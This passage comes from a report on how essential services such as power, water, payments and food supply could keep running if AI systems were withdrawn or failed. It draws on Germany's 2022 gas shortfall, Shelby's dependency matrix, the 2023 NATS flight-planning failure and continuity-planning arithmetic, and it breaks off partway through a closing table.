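He acknowledged that substitution works best in a wealthy economy and when only part of the supply is lost, leaving enough for essential uses. Germany's oil supply in 1944 did not meet the second condition. Germany was already making synthetic oil to replace the natural oil it lacked. It then lost access to Romania's oilfields in August, and Allied bombing cut synthetic output below what Germany was using. By December its army was planning an offensive that relied on capturing enemy fuel.

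The power cuts in Texas also show that a fallback delivering 60% of normal output is enough only if the operator can choose who gets it. At their worst, the cuts came to about 28% of peak demand, which Olson might have expected a rich state to survive without so many deaths. To do that, the state would have needed to send the remaining electricity to the most important uses. The power companies could not, because they had never identified many of the circuits that fed gas facilities.

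### Germany without Russian gas

Olson's argument had a large modern test in 2022. Germany had been getting 55% of its gas from Russia. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Moll, Schularick and several other economists predicted that a sudden end to Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6–12%. The chancellor warned that entire industries would have to shut down and called it irresponsible to rely on the economists' models (Marginal Revolution, *Substitutes Are Everywhere*, 2023).

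Russia began to cut deliveries in June 2022 and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll and colleagues calculate that from July 2022 to March 2023 Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its normal consumption. Extra imports from Norway and other countries supplied 33% of normal consumption, and Germans used about 20% less gas than usual. Together these covered the loss and added gas to storage. The economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year and then stagnated.

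Production in the most energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but other industries declined only slightly, and the feared chain of closures did not happen. The chemical company BASF, whose chief executive had asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, made much less ammonia at its main German site and imported it from abroad. An ammonia plant can't run without gas, but its customers can use ammonia made elsewhere. An economy can therefore usually adapt more easily than the individual factories in it, and an engineer who is right that his own process has no substitute may still overestimate the harm to the country.

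The economists had also used a short form of Baqaee and Farhi's correction to check their forecast:

loss ≈ (share of spending × cut) + ½ × (rise in that share × cut)

The first term is Hulten's, and the second grows when buyers can't switch to another input, because they then pay almost any price and the input takes up more of their spending. If gas is 1.2% of spending and is cut by 30% (0.36 in the formula's logarithms), Hulten's term gives a loss of 0.4%. If the share quadruples to 4.8%, the second term adds 0.6%, bringing the total to about 1%. The share of spending on gas actually rose from about 1% to about 4%.

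Moll and colleagues are evaluating their own work, and nobody can observe how Germany would have fared if it had kept its Russian gas. The results do rule out the most pessimistic forecasts. A 12% loss would fit those figures only if Germany had otherwise been on course to grow by about 12%, which is absurd. But the results can't show whether the true cost was 1% or 3%. Moll and colleagues also concede that their model left out the way high energy bills reduce other spending, which then leads to job losses.

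Gas-fired power stations were the exception. The economists had thought these stations could use 45% less gas, but they used only 2% less, partly because French nuclear plants produced less than usual and a drought reduced hydropower. Households and factories made nearly all of the savings. Gas use was hardest to cut in electricity generation, which almost every other function needs.

The German case is a better guide to losing one AI provider than to losing all machine learning. Germany mostly replaced Russian gas with gas from other suppliers, as a company can do if it loses one provider's model and signs up with another. If operators lose all machine learning, they can't buy a replacement from another country.

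The other feature is how much time there is to find a substitute. Economists expect substitution to get easier as the months pass. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but one German firm did it given long enough. Germany had most of the spring and summer before it needed to heat its homes, while ERCOT's operators had nine minutes.

### An order for the fallbacks

Germany and Texas differ most in how soon a failure in one place stopped something else. That suggests building fallbacks first for the functions whose loss would stop the most other critical functions soonest.

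To find these dependencies, a planner goes through the critical functions one at a time and asks which others would stop without each one, and when. A function doesn't count if it only gets slower or more expensive, can switch to something else, or has enough in stock to last the period. Indirect effects count. If losing power stops the water supply after 12 hours, and losing water stops a food factory a day later, the factory stops 36 hours after the power fails, unless the lack of power has stopped it sooner.

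The table applies the rule to the five basic functions, using rough judgements about a rich country.

| Function lost | Others that stop within a day | Others that stop within about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Card payments, and communications and water once their backup power runs out | Much of the food supply |
| Communications | Most card payments | Food deliveries that depend on electronic orders |
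| Water | Few | Food processing, and power stations that need fresh water for cooling |
| Payments | Few | Food supply, if shops can't pay their suppliers |
| Food | None | None |

Other functions depend on power most, by a wide margin. When it failed in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, phones and card payments failed too. Communications come second, and either water or payments could reasonably be third. The order also depends on how long an outage lasts, because losing water stops little else in the first hour but much more by the end of the week.

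Food ranks last, although people would starve without it, because the rule measures only how functions affect one another. Whether a function needs a fallback at all still depends on the direct harm to people from losing it, which the official lists are meant to measure. Food therefore needs a fallback despite ranking last.

Some functions depend on each other, so a failure in one can stop the other, as happened with gas and electricity in Texas. These functions should share a place in the order, and a fallback for one will fail if it relies on the other. Electricity and communications may be another such pair, since crews who restore the grid by hand need to talk to each other, and phone masts need power.

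A stock can sometimes take the place of a fallback. Larger batteries at phone masts, for example, could move communications from the functions that stop within a day of a power failure to those that stop within a week. Fewer functions would then depend on power in the first day, and power operators would have longer to restore it.

Olson's distinction between goods and uses can make the order more precise. Protecting the whole phone network may be impossible, but a few dozen radios for grid crews are cheap. If the crews can't restore power without talking to each other, their communication belongs near the top of the list, above almost every other use of the phone network.

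## Where would removing AI stop an essential service today?

Few essential services seem likely to stop if they lost their AI today. Power system operators mostly use AI for forecasting, planning and advice, so losing it would probably raise costs before it caused blackouts. Payments are the most likely exception, because a bank may refuse to release money that no model has screened. Conclusions about water, food and communications are more tentative because they rely on general guidance for industrial plants rather than counts of the AI systems operators use.

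### Better with AI, or impossible without it

As an invented example, suppose a grid operator's machine-learning forecast of the next day's demand is off by 2% on average, and its older statistical forecast by 4%. On a day with 60,000 megawatts of demand, the typical errors are 1,200 and 2,400 megawatts. An operator that loses the better forecast can keep supplying electricity by holding an extra 1,200 megawatts of power stations on standby, though customers pay more.

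Suppose a grid operator uses an AI forecast to decide how many power stations to start. If the operator retired its older forecast years ago and nobody left on the staff can run it, removing the AI would leave the operator guessing. The same AI would merely improve the service if another way of doing its job still existed and was fast enough; otherwise, the service would stop without it. Spare capacity also matters because it can cover the larger errors of a less accurate forecast. In February 2021, Texas had no idle power stations to do this.

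How soon removing AI would noticeably affect a service depends on what the AI does. Some systems control equipment directly, such as a valve that may stop moving within seconds if the AI is removed. Other systems advise operators, who can still make decisions without them, but more slowly. Much AI supports services less directly, through forecasts, maintenance plans, fraud screening and software development. If programmers lose their coding assistant, existing software keeps running, but repairs take longer to arrive.

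### Power

Energy companies have used some kinds of AI for decades (Kroposki, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists two modest current uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. Both inform later decisions. ERCOT describes real-time recommendations to operators as something machine learning can offer, and it considers language models too unreliable for critical applications without expert oversight. ERCOT may have expanded its use of AI since publishing this in August 2025.

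Other grid projects mostly use AI to advise people. California's grid operator is running a pilot in which a language model helps staff check and coordinate requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. If the pilot ended, staff would presumably go back to handling the requests without the model. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a tool that helps control-room operators deal with alarms, using a model that runs on site. At a 2025 industry conference, companies showed AI for planning, permits, technical documents and the dispatch of power sources, but their work on optimising control rooms was only beginning, according to Latitude Media's *The promise and peril of AI for the grid*.

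*Market Insight*, from the industry research firm Verdantix, also reports that utilities are adopting AI quickly for forecasting and planning, but that security, regulation and operational risk limit its use in autonomous real-time control.

A survey by S&P Global suggests that energy and utility companies want to use AI widely, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if they lost it now. Of the respondents from these companies, 27% said that agentic AI was already integrated across their organisation, compared with 18% of all respondents. About a quarter of the AI projects these companies had funded in the past year aimed at full autonomy. But such a survey counts an agent that processes invoices the same as one that switches a transformer, and the projects may not achieve the autonomy they aim for.

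None of these sources reliably measures how much of the power supply depends on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, tried to sort grid-control products into four levels, from no AI to AI built into the core of the product. Researchers used a language model to extract information from vendors' public material, and experts then reviewed it. INL warns that vendors may exaggerate and that it hasn't tested their claims. Even a perfect classification would only describe what the products can do, and a utility may never have turned on their AI features.

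Organizations also define AI differently. ERCOT counts linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, as machine learning. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate class regression as traditional statistics in their guidance on AI in operational technology. A utility that forecasts with a regression spreadsheet could therefore count as an AI user in one survey and not in another.

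### Water, food, payments and communications

The guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate describes what AI can do at each level of an industrial plant. Some modern controllers run small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. At higher levels, models check for early signs of faults, predict when machines will need maintenance, and make recommendations to operators. The guidance mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no figures for either, so a water company could use it to work out where to check for AI, but not to estimate how much it has.

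The table combines that guidance with the evidence on power. Its entries for water, food and communications are judgements about typical arrangements in a rich country, so a planner would need to check them with each operator.

| Function | Direct control | Advice | Upstream work | Likely effect of removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Limited | Alarms, maintenance requests | Demand forecasts, planning | Higher costs and less warning of trouble |
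| Water | Possible in newer controllers | Fault warnings | Demand forecasts, maintenance plans | Higher pumping costs where fixed-rule controls remain |
| Food | Robots in some warehouses | Suggested orders | Sales forecasts | More waste and gaps on shelves, and some warehouses might stop |
| Payments | Automatic refusal of suspicious payments | Alerts for fraud staff | Fraud screening, software writing | Delays, or a stop where no other screening exists |
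| Communications | Automatic tuning of networks | Fault warnings | Capacity planning | Slower repairs and poorer service at busy times |

The most reassuring practical evidence comes from water. Staff in Minot managed by reading gauges by hand for 16 hours after losing the whole system for monitoring and controlling the plant, a bigger loss than a forecasting model would be. Their success is little evidence that a plant built without gauges could do the same.

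Removing AI could stop work at a few points in the food supply. If a learning system directs the robots in a warehouse built without aisles for people, workers may be unable to reach the food once that system is removed. How much this matters depends on how many such warehouses a country has and whether ordinary ones could take over their deliveries. A supermarket that loses its sales forecast, by contrast, can reorder last week's quantities.

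Losing a fraud-screening model can stop payments if a bank requires the model's score before releasing them. The best available figures on AI use are nearly two years old and cover the whole British financial sector. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, which found that about three quarters of firms were already using AI. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, though only a small fraction were fully autonomous. The survey measured adoption, but not how many payments would have stopped without AI.

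### Keeping a person who can run the plant

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise plant operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision. They urge particular caution when AI influences the controls directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. If AI changes the logic that runs the equipment, operators should build in points where a person can intervene. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these plants.

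Much of the advice aims to keep manual operation possible. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. Operators should list their AI components and whatever relies on them, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should let operators turn off AI features. Operators should also ask vendors whether a product can work without a constant internet connection.

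The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much output a plant must be able to deliver by hand. Human oversight doesn't guarantee a fallback either. The agencies expect it to keep people in practice, and it may, if operators regularly work out the answer themselves. Someone who has spent five years approving a model's recommendations may be able to reject a bad one but still not know how to work out the right action without the model.

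### Shelby's matrix

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, thinks regulators have concentrated on whether AI is trustworthy and paid too little attention to whether services can survive its loss. An AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented, and still leave a bank helpless on the day its supplier withdraws it. His framework, written for financial firms in Britain and Europe, has five steps:

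1. List every AI component that each important service relies on, including those inside products bought from other companies.
2. Classify each component by its criticality and its substitutability.
3. Decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before the firm treats it as having failed, as well as how long the service may be unavailable.
4. Provide a fallback and practise using it.
5. Add up the dependence on each AI provider across all the firm's services.

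An AI component's criticality is how much it contributes to an important service and how badly that service would suffer if the component failed. Shelby also sorts components into three classes by substitutability. A component is **substitutable** if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is **degradable** if the service could revert to a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, before the disruption became intolerable. It is **irreducible** if it has no workable fallback, so the service fails when the AI does.

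He combines the two measures into four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set limits for running without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it and keep it from spreading into critical services |
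| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

The tiers don't mention a component that is degradable but of low criticality, which would presumably belong in Tier 4.

The third step deals with a failure that ordinary continuity plans can miss. Shelby describes a loan-scoring model that keeps answering on time but becomes less and less accurate as the lender moves into a new group of customers. A monitor that checks only whether the model responds would not detect this, so staff would have no reason to switch to the fallback.

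For the fourth step, a manual fallback works only if the firm has the staff, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise it often enough. A written procedure alone isn't enough. Where a firm has replaced a manual process with AI and let the old process decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and the component irreducible, even if the firm's records list a fallback. One of his examples is a Tier 2 customer-service chatbot backed by a call centre. Each round of job cuts at the call centre moves the chatbot closer to Tier 1.

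The fifth step identifies dependence that builds up from small uses. If one provider's model runs the chatbot, drafts internal documents and reads new customers' paperwork, losing it would disrupt all three tasks at once, even if none is critical on its own.

Shelby's classes also depend on how much AI is lost, which he leaves largely implicit. If a bank loses one provider but can quickly switch to another company's model, the component is substitutable. If it loses all machine learning, the component is irreducible unless the bank also has a non-AI method. A planner would therefore need to classify each component separately for each kind of loss. Shelby acknowledges that his classification is qualitative, and his examples are illustrations rather than records of real firms, so nobody yet knows whether two assessors would put the same system in the same tier.

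### How a bank makes its AI irreplaceable

Shelby's most useful example is transaction monitoring, the checking of payments for signs of crime. In it, a firm replaces its rules engine, software that flags payments according to rules people have written, with a machine-learning model. The model is degradable and sits in Tier 2 as long as the firm keeps the engine in working order. It becomes irreducible and moves to Tier 1 if the firm scraps the engine and has no other non-AI method.

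Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and has enough staff to review 2,000. Its old engine flagged 20,000 payments a day, while its new AI model flags only 2,000. If the bank has to withdraw the model and return to the old engine, its staff can review only a tenth of the flagged payments.

With the old engine, the bank can still pass 980,000 payments, or 98% of the total, without delay. Staff can review 2,000 of the 20,000 flagged payments. The bank has to hold the other 18,000, release them unchecked, or narrow the rules so that the engine flags fewer. Customers would complain and some fraud would get through, but most people would get paid.

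Without the engine, staff can still review 2,000 payments, but that is now only 0.2% of the total, so the bank must either hold almost all payments or release almost all of them unchecked. Scrapping the engine did not change the model, and on an ordinary day it would have looked like a sensible saving.

The bank example also shows that an "irreducible" dependence on AI can come from a rule as well as from a technical limit. The bank's computers could still move the money, but payments would stop because the bank or its regulator wouldn't accept them unscreened. A regulator that agreed in advance to let small payments through for a day could keep much of the service running without any AI. The regulator would have to decide how much fraud to tolerate, and it would be better to decide that before the model becomes unavailable.

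Keeping the engine also costs money, because criminals change their methods and rules that nobody updates will gradually stop catching them. Shelby recommends that the bank consider maintaining a set of fallback rules, which means paying people to look after a system it hopes never to use.

### Three hours in September

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) all had outages. They are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three companies to have one at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says that all three fixed their problems within two to three hours. The published times vary a little more than that:

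| Company | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Company reported a fix | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| xAI | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| OpenAI | 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. | 1 hour 32 minutes |

All three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). Service may have returned for some users before the companies declared the incidents over.

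After the June withdrawal, customers could still move to another provider's model. In September, customers whose fallback for Claude was ChatGPT could use neither for a while. xAI blamed Grok's outage on its Memphis data centre and apologised to the "compute partners" that also use its computers, while OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's outage on a routing error. Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI's parent company, SpaceX, but nobody has confirmed that this caused Claude's outage. Some people suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT. This is unproven, but such overloading would be a serious problem for a fallback that thousands of companies plan to use at the same time.

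The outages show that a second contract alone is weak protection. Ticong recommends removing the main model from a task to test whether employees can finish it with the fallback, without asking for access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer.

The chatbot outages provide much less evidence about essential services. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records disruption for thousands of users and no physical harm. This is weak evidence because the entry is an AI-generated summary, not an official OECD finding, and a water company disrupted by the outages might not have told anyone.

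Even a complete record of the outage would be a poor test, because many requests still got through. Most of the machine-learning models inside plants and banks probably kept working too, since they don't usually run at a chatbot company. Three hours is long enough to expose a task that needs a hosted model every minute, such as answering customers, but too short for anyone to miss a maintenance plan, run down a stock of food or discover that a manual team can't keep going through a second night. Over that time, yesterday's demand forecast would still have been good enough to use.

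### Would most services only slow down?

Johnny Yu, who studies data storage and recovery at the research firm IDC, argues that AI still usually speeds applications up and is not a core part of how they work. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, he says a company's first job after a disaster is still to restore its critical services to a stable state. If he is right, most services would be slower, more expensive and more error-prone without AI, and planners should worry more about losing electricity than about losing an AI model.

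Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that AI is becoming operational infrastructure. He was talking mainly about customer service, software development and business processes, where a short interruption can be expensive but doesn't endanger anyone. Both analysts could therefore be right about different work. Yu also accepts that a company that relies heavily on a hosted model has few good options during an outage. It can keep copies of its prompts and outputs, but it can't restore the model, and as far as he knows it can't transfer an unfinished conversation to another model.

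The evidence about power favors Yu's view, because the uses that ERCOT and California's grid operator describe all have an obvious slower alternative. His view is less convincing for payments, where a slower alternative may be of no use to someone waiting at a till. It also applies only to the present, because a company can replace AI that speeds up work with staff only while it still employs them, and the saving that justified buying the AI may have come from letting them go.

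If utilities bought controls that can't run without AI, or banks scrapped their last rules engines, that would be evidence that essential services had come to depend on AI. So would control rooms employing fewer people than they need to run the system by hand. Higher adoption figures wouldn't show this, since a company can use AI everywhere and still be able to work without it. An outage at an AI provider that cut off water or stopped card payments would prove that the service depended on AI, but it would seriously harm the public. Operators could find out with less harm by switching off their own models for a day, and then for a week, while they can still switch them back on.

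## How are a minimum level and a fallback period worked out?

Suppose a planner switches off an AI system for a day and a service stops. Before building a fallback, the planner needs to know how soon the service must restart, how much of it people need, and how long the fallback must last. Continuity planners have a standard method for working these out. They developed it for fires, floods and computer failures, but most of it applies to AI with little change because it starts from the harm caused by losing a service.

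### From harm to a target

A hypothetical company supplies oxygen cylinders to a region's hospitals and uses a machine-learning model to decide which lorry goes where. Its planner first lists the company's activities and asks what would happen if each one stopped.

| Activity | After a day | After a week | After a month | Longest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning deliveries | Hospital stocks fall | Small hospitals have run out | All hospitals have run out | 1 day |
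| Inspecting returned cylinders | No harm | Fewer cylinders are ready to fill | Too few safe cylinders remain | 1 week |
| Sending invoices | No harm | Income arrives late | The company can't pay its drivers | 3 weeks |

The last column gives the **maximum tolerable outage**, the longest time a function can be absent before the harm becomes unacceptable. The planner has to judge what harm is unacceptable, because no formula can determine this. The smallest hospitals would run out of oxygen after two days without deliveries, so the planner allows an outage of one day and keeps the other for the lorries to get there.

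The planner then sets the minimum service level at essential demand, which is 50 cylinders a day. The hospitals normally use 80, but 30 of those are for operations that can wait a few weeks.

After setting the minimum level, the planner lists the resources needed to meet it, such as dispatchers who can plan routes by hand, drivers, telephones and a printed list of hospitals. A planner who started with the available dispatchers might set the minimum at whatever they could deliver.

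FEMA, the US emergency management agency, requires federal agencies to follow a more detailed version of this method, set out in its *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024). For each essential function, an agency describes what the function produces, when people need it, and whether the agency could change it in an emergency and still fulfil its mission. The agency then lists the leaders, staff, equipment, data and sites that the function requires, and looks for threats and weak points.

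FEMA wants these entries to be specific. One of its examples is four licensed civil engineers with security clearance, experienced in inspecting roads and bridges, at an alternate site within eight hours. This detail lets an agency check whether it has the people it needs, which a requirement for "adequate staff" would not.

An agency using this method would normally list an AI model under equipment and systems, where it would have to set a maximum downtime for the model. The method has no separate heading for AI.

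### What American and British rules require

FEMA ranks essential functions at three levels. The highest consists of eight national functions, such as defending the country and stabilising the economy. An agency's "primary mission essential functions" are those it must perform without interruption to support the national ones. Its other "mission essential functions" come from its own legal mission, and it can't postpone them for longer than their maximum downtime. It can postpone everything else until the emergency is over.

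Agencies list work such as keeping the computers running as "essential supporting activities", separate from essential functions, even if those functions would stop without it. Running an AI model would often belong on the same list, so a planner who read only the ranked functions could overlook it.

An agency must be able to resume all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan and sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations return. Some functions can't stop at all. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) also requires agencies to include continuity requirements covering at least 30 days in their contracts where applicable. Both directives were still in circulation in August 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Continuity Programs* (2026). They bind federal agencies but not power companies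 or grocers, which can still use the method.

As Shelby describes the rules, British financial regulators require each firm to identify its important business services and set an **impact tolerance** for each, meaning the maximum tolerable duration or extent of a disruption. The firm must then show that it can stay within that tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. These obligations have applied in full since 2025, and the Financial Conduct Authority has said they cover AI like any other technology.

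A bank therefore has to decide which losses of AI are plausible. After the June withdrawal, it would be hard to argue that losing one provider's model is implausible. Losing all machine learning at once has never happened, so a bank could reasonably leave it out of its scenarios, although its fallback may be least prepared for that loss.

Many companies follow ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, which has its own names for similar ideas.

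| Idea | FEMA | ISO 22301 | British financial regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest acceptable absence | Maximum tolerable downtime | Maximum tolerable period of disruption | Impact tolerance, stated as a duration |
| Lowest acceptable output | Performance measures for each output | Minimum acceptable capacity | Impact tolerance, stated as an extent |
| Target time for restarting | Recovery time objective, mainly for data | Recovery time objective | Left to the firm |

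A tolerance stated only as a duration can fail to cover an AI system that keeps running but gives bad answers. Suppose the oxygen company's model starts sending too few cylinders to small hospitals on Monday morning. Staff notice on Tuesday evening, and the dispatchers need another six hours to take over. The company has exceeded its one-day limit even though the lorries never stopped. Its maximum tolerable outage has to include the time needed to notice the problem, decide to withdraw the model and start the fallback. FEMA's 12 hours, by contrast, begin only when an agency activates its plan.

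Shelby recommends checking a model's answers against test cases, which could catch such a failure sooner. He concedes that this is harder when an outside provider runs the model and may change it without notice.

### How long a stock lasts

A fallback that delivers less than essential demand can still be enough for a while if there is a stock to draw on. The arithmetic is simple:

days the stock lasts = S ÷ (E − F)

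When E is greater than F, the stock lasts S / (E − F) days, where S is the stock, E is essential demand per day and F is the fallback's daily output. Suppose the region's hospitals hold 500 cylinders and need 50 a day, and the dispatchers can deliver 30 a day by hand. The stock falls by 20 a day, so it lasts 25 days.

If an epidemic doubles essential demand to 100 a day while the stock and the fallback stay the same, the stock falls by 70 a day and lasts about 7 days, less than a third as long as before. A planner who uses demand from an ordinary week could badly overestimate how long the hospitals can last in a crisis.

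A planner who already knows how long the fallback must hold can turn the formula round to find the output it needs: F = E − S ÷ T, where T is the number of days. With 500 cylinders in stock and essential demand of 50 a day, the answers are:

| Days the fallback must last | Cylinders to deliver each day |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 30 |
| 30 | 34 |
| 90 | 45 |
| No end date | 50 |

The hospitals could manage for ten days without any deliveries. Spread over 90 days, the same stock provides fewer than six cylinders a day, so the dispatchers have to supply nearly everything.

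The formula assumes that the stock is where people can use it. The 500 cylinders help because they are already in the hospitals. If they were at the company's depot, they wouldn't help much, because without its AI the company is short of people to plan the deliveries. The formula also treats the hospitals as one large store. In practice some would run out well before day 25 unless the dispatchers supplied them first.

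### The work that piles up

Some work leaves a backlog when it stops. If cylinder inspections stop for a day, the company has to catch up on them later, but a hospital doesn't need extra oxygen the next day to make up for what it missed.

Suppose the inspectors also rely on AI, and without it they work at 30% of normal capacity for ten days. They do three days' work and leave seven days' work undone. When the AI returns, cylinders keep arriving at the normal rate. If the inspectors can handle 10% more than that, they clear a tenth of a day's work from the backlog each day and need 70 days to catch up.

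days to clear the backlog = D × (1 − c) ÷ s

D is the length of the disruption in days, c is the capacity of the fallback, and s is the spare capacity afterwards, with c and s both given as shares of normal output. The inspectors would need 35 days to catch up if they had 20% spare capacity, and would never catch up if they had none. A company may buy AI partly to cut spare capacity.

A planner can use the backlog to set the longest acceptable fallback period. Suppose inspectors work at 30% of their normal rate during an outage and have 10% spare capacity to catch up once the AI returns. If the company can tolerate at most 30 days of late inspections after the AI returns, the fallback can last only about four days.

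### The British air traffic failure of 2023

Planners rarely get to compare manual and automatic work in a real emergency. They could on 28 August 2023, when NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, lost the system that converts airlines' flight plans into data for controllers. It was a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation. The system followed rules that programmers had written, so the case is an analogy for losing AI rather than an example of it.

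The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The flight plan contained the code DVL for two places, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to avoid giving controllers false information. A backup system with its own power supply took over, ran the same software on the same flight plan, and also shut down, leaving both systems out of action within about 20 seconds.

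The backup protected NATS against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the software. A second copy of the same AI model would have the same weakness.

Staff then entered flight data by hand. The automatic system typically processed 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while the staff could manage about 60, or 7.5% of that. NATS had set up manual entry, with seven terminals at its main centre, to correct the few plans the system rejected. Staff at its other centre had no training in entering complete plans.

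NATS also had a stock, because its computers always stored the next four hours of flight data. It could therefore limit traffic in stages:

| Time | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|
| 8:32 a.m. | None, but automatic processing stopped |
| 11:00 a.m. | 360 |
| 12:30 p.m. | 60 |
| 1:00 p.m. | 30 |
| 3:24 p.m. | NATS began to ease the limits |
| 6:03 p.m. | None |

The stock formula is too optimistic here. Four hours of data at 800 plans an hour is 3,200 plans. With a shortfall of 740 an hour, they should have lasted about 4.3 hours, but NATS had to limit traffic after two and a half. It told the review that it would need limits after about two hours, however much data it stored, because airlines keep changing routes and departure times and staff can't correct the stored plans fast enough. A utility that printed a week of AI forecasts as a fallback would have the same problem, because the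 forecasts could go out of date long before they ran out.

Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., about six hours after it stopped, but NATS didn't lift the last limits until nine and a half hours after the failure. The engineers had taken more than four hours to call the software's manufacturer, which found a solution within about 30 minutes. Estimates of how long a fallback must last should therefore include time to find the right person, make the repair and restart the service.

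About 75% of the day's planned flights still operated, according to NATS, although manual entry ran at 7.5% of the automatic rate. This was because the stored data kept flights moving at first and the limits applied for only part of the day. A planner who used 7.5% as the degraded capacity of British air travel would have greatly underestimated that day's traffic. In a failure lasting a week, however, traffic would fall far below 75%, because the stored data would run out within hours.

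The backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week. If a quarter of one day's passengers miss their flights and later flights have 5% of their seats free, the backlog formula gives five days to move them all.

The failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost about £75 million to £100 million. NATS estimated that raising manual entry to 80% of automatic capacity would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million a year. It also said that manual entry on that scale would cause more errors and make flying less safe. The review panel agreed that the increase wasn't justified, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

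The decision looks closer on cost alone. Extra staff who could have prevented the whole loss would have paid for themselves if a failure this large happened at least once every seven to nine years. The system had been running for almost five years when it failed. In practice, the staff would have prevented only part of the loss, and the safety objection is stronger than the financial one. NATS would also have had to pay the staff, while airlines bore about £65 million of the loss.

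### Three months cut off from other networks

Australia asks infrastructure operators to plan for a much longer period. In its CI Fortify guidance of October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate asks them to be able to maintain critical services for three months with their vital control systems cut off from every other network, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely using spare parts and backups stored offline.

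The agency defines critical services as those that are needed to "sustain the survival of Australians" or that support national security and economic stability. That range is wide, since a water company planning only for survival would aim for far less capacity than one that also wanted to keep factories open. The agency tells operators to put critical services first, even if other services suffer for a while. It gives no calculation for the three months.

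Isolating a network breaks any automated process that runs between it and another network. In a typical water company, the plant's computers might send meter readings to the billing office, order chemicals from a supplier and report pressures to a neighbouring utility. Once the company isolates the plant, staff will probably have to do all of this by hand.

The July 2026 guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with foreign partners, sets out a procedure for achieving this aim. Operators have to set a target for vital customers in physical units and keep any loss of quality to a level those customers can accept. They record every connection to the vital systems, how quickly they would need to restore it and how much data loss they could tolerate. They also decide in advance what would trigger each stage of isolation.

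Much of the new advice concerns hidden dependencies. A plant may look independent but use the head office's computers to check passwords, or set its clocks from the internet. If those connections were cut, its pumps could still work but nobody might be able to log in to control them. The agencies recommend isolating all the vital systems at once in a test, because testing one system alone may not reveal everything it relies on. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

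The agencies warn that operators isolating their plants at the same time would compete for fuel, chemicals, equipment vendors and specialists in computer attacks. A widespread withdrawal of AI could cause similar competition for other providers' computing capacity, or for retired staff who remember how to do the work by hand.

Isolated computers miss security updates, and staff who carry data to them on USB drives may also bring in malicious software. Where complete isolation isn't feasible, the agencies ask operators to protect the remaining connections with strong encryption and to prepare to rebuild quickly.

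### Isolation is not operation without AI

Neither edition of CI Fortify covers AI. A model inside the plant can keep running during isolation, so passing an isolation test is no evidence that the staff could work without that model. A plant could also fail the test because nobody could log in, even though it can run well without AI.

An operator could test both in the same exercise by first isolating the plant, then switching off the models inside it and seeing what else stopped. It should also switch off the AI with the network still connected, because a withdrawal would usually happen that way, and staff could still telephone a colleague or look up a manual online.

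An on-site model might also become less reliable over three months of isolation. A model that predicts water demand may need weather forecasts from outside, and it can't learn from events it has no data on. An operator whose AI works at first might have to rely on people by the end of the period.

### Choosing a period for AI

Official periods vary widely because they serve different purposes.

| Who | Period | Purpose |
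|---|---|---|
| Households in many countries | About 72 hours | Manage until help arrives |
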